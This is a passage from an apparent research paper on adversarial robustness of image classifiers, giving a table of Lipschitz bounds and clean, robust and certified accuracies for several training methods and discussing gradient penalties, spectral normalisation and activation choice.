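| Ordinary | 1.52 billion | 481 million | 87.7 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 22,700 | 18,500 | 80.7 | 70.8 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 18,200 | 13,200 | 80.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 |
| BCP (global bound) | 11.4 | 11.1 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| Huang and colleagues (local bound) | 7.9 | 6.7 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |

TRADES was 11.5 points more accurate under attack than BCP and 14.3 points more accurate on clean images, but its Lipschitz bounds were far too large to certify anything. Adversarial training and TRADES both search the ball around each training image, so we cannot infer from their results how well a penalty on the gradient at the centre alone would work. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient penalty nearly matched adversarial training at the smallest radius on ImageNet, which suggests it might also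 do well at the small radius in this comparison.

Martnishn and Anderson trained the same networks with an input-gradient penalty and with spectral normalisation, but they measured gradients and did not attack the networks. Neither experiment is therefore an adequate test of which approach is more robust under attack.

Even choosing the network for such a test is difficult. Gradient penalties work much better with GELU than with ReLU, but GELU has a maximum slope of about 1.13, so twenty GELU layers would multiply the global bound by about 11. Rescaling each activation would prevent this but would flatten the network. GroupSort suits a global constraint better, but it has kinks like those that make gradient penalties hard to train with ReLU. A fair comparison may have to use the activation that suits each method and match the networks only in size and training time.
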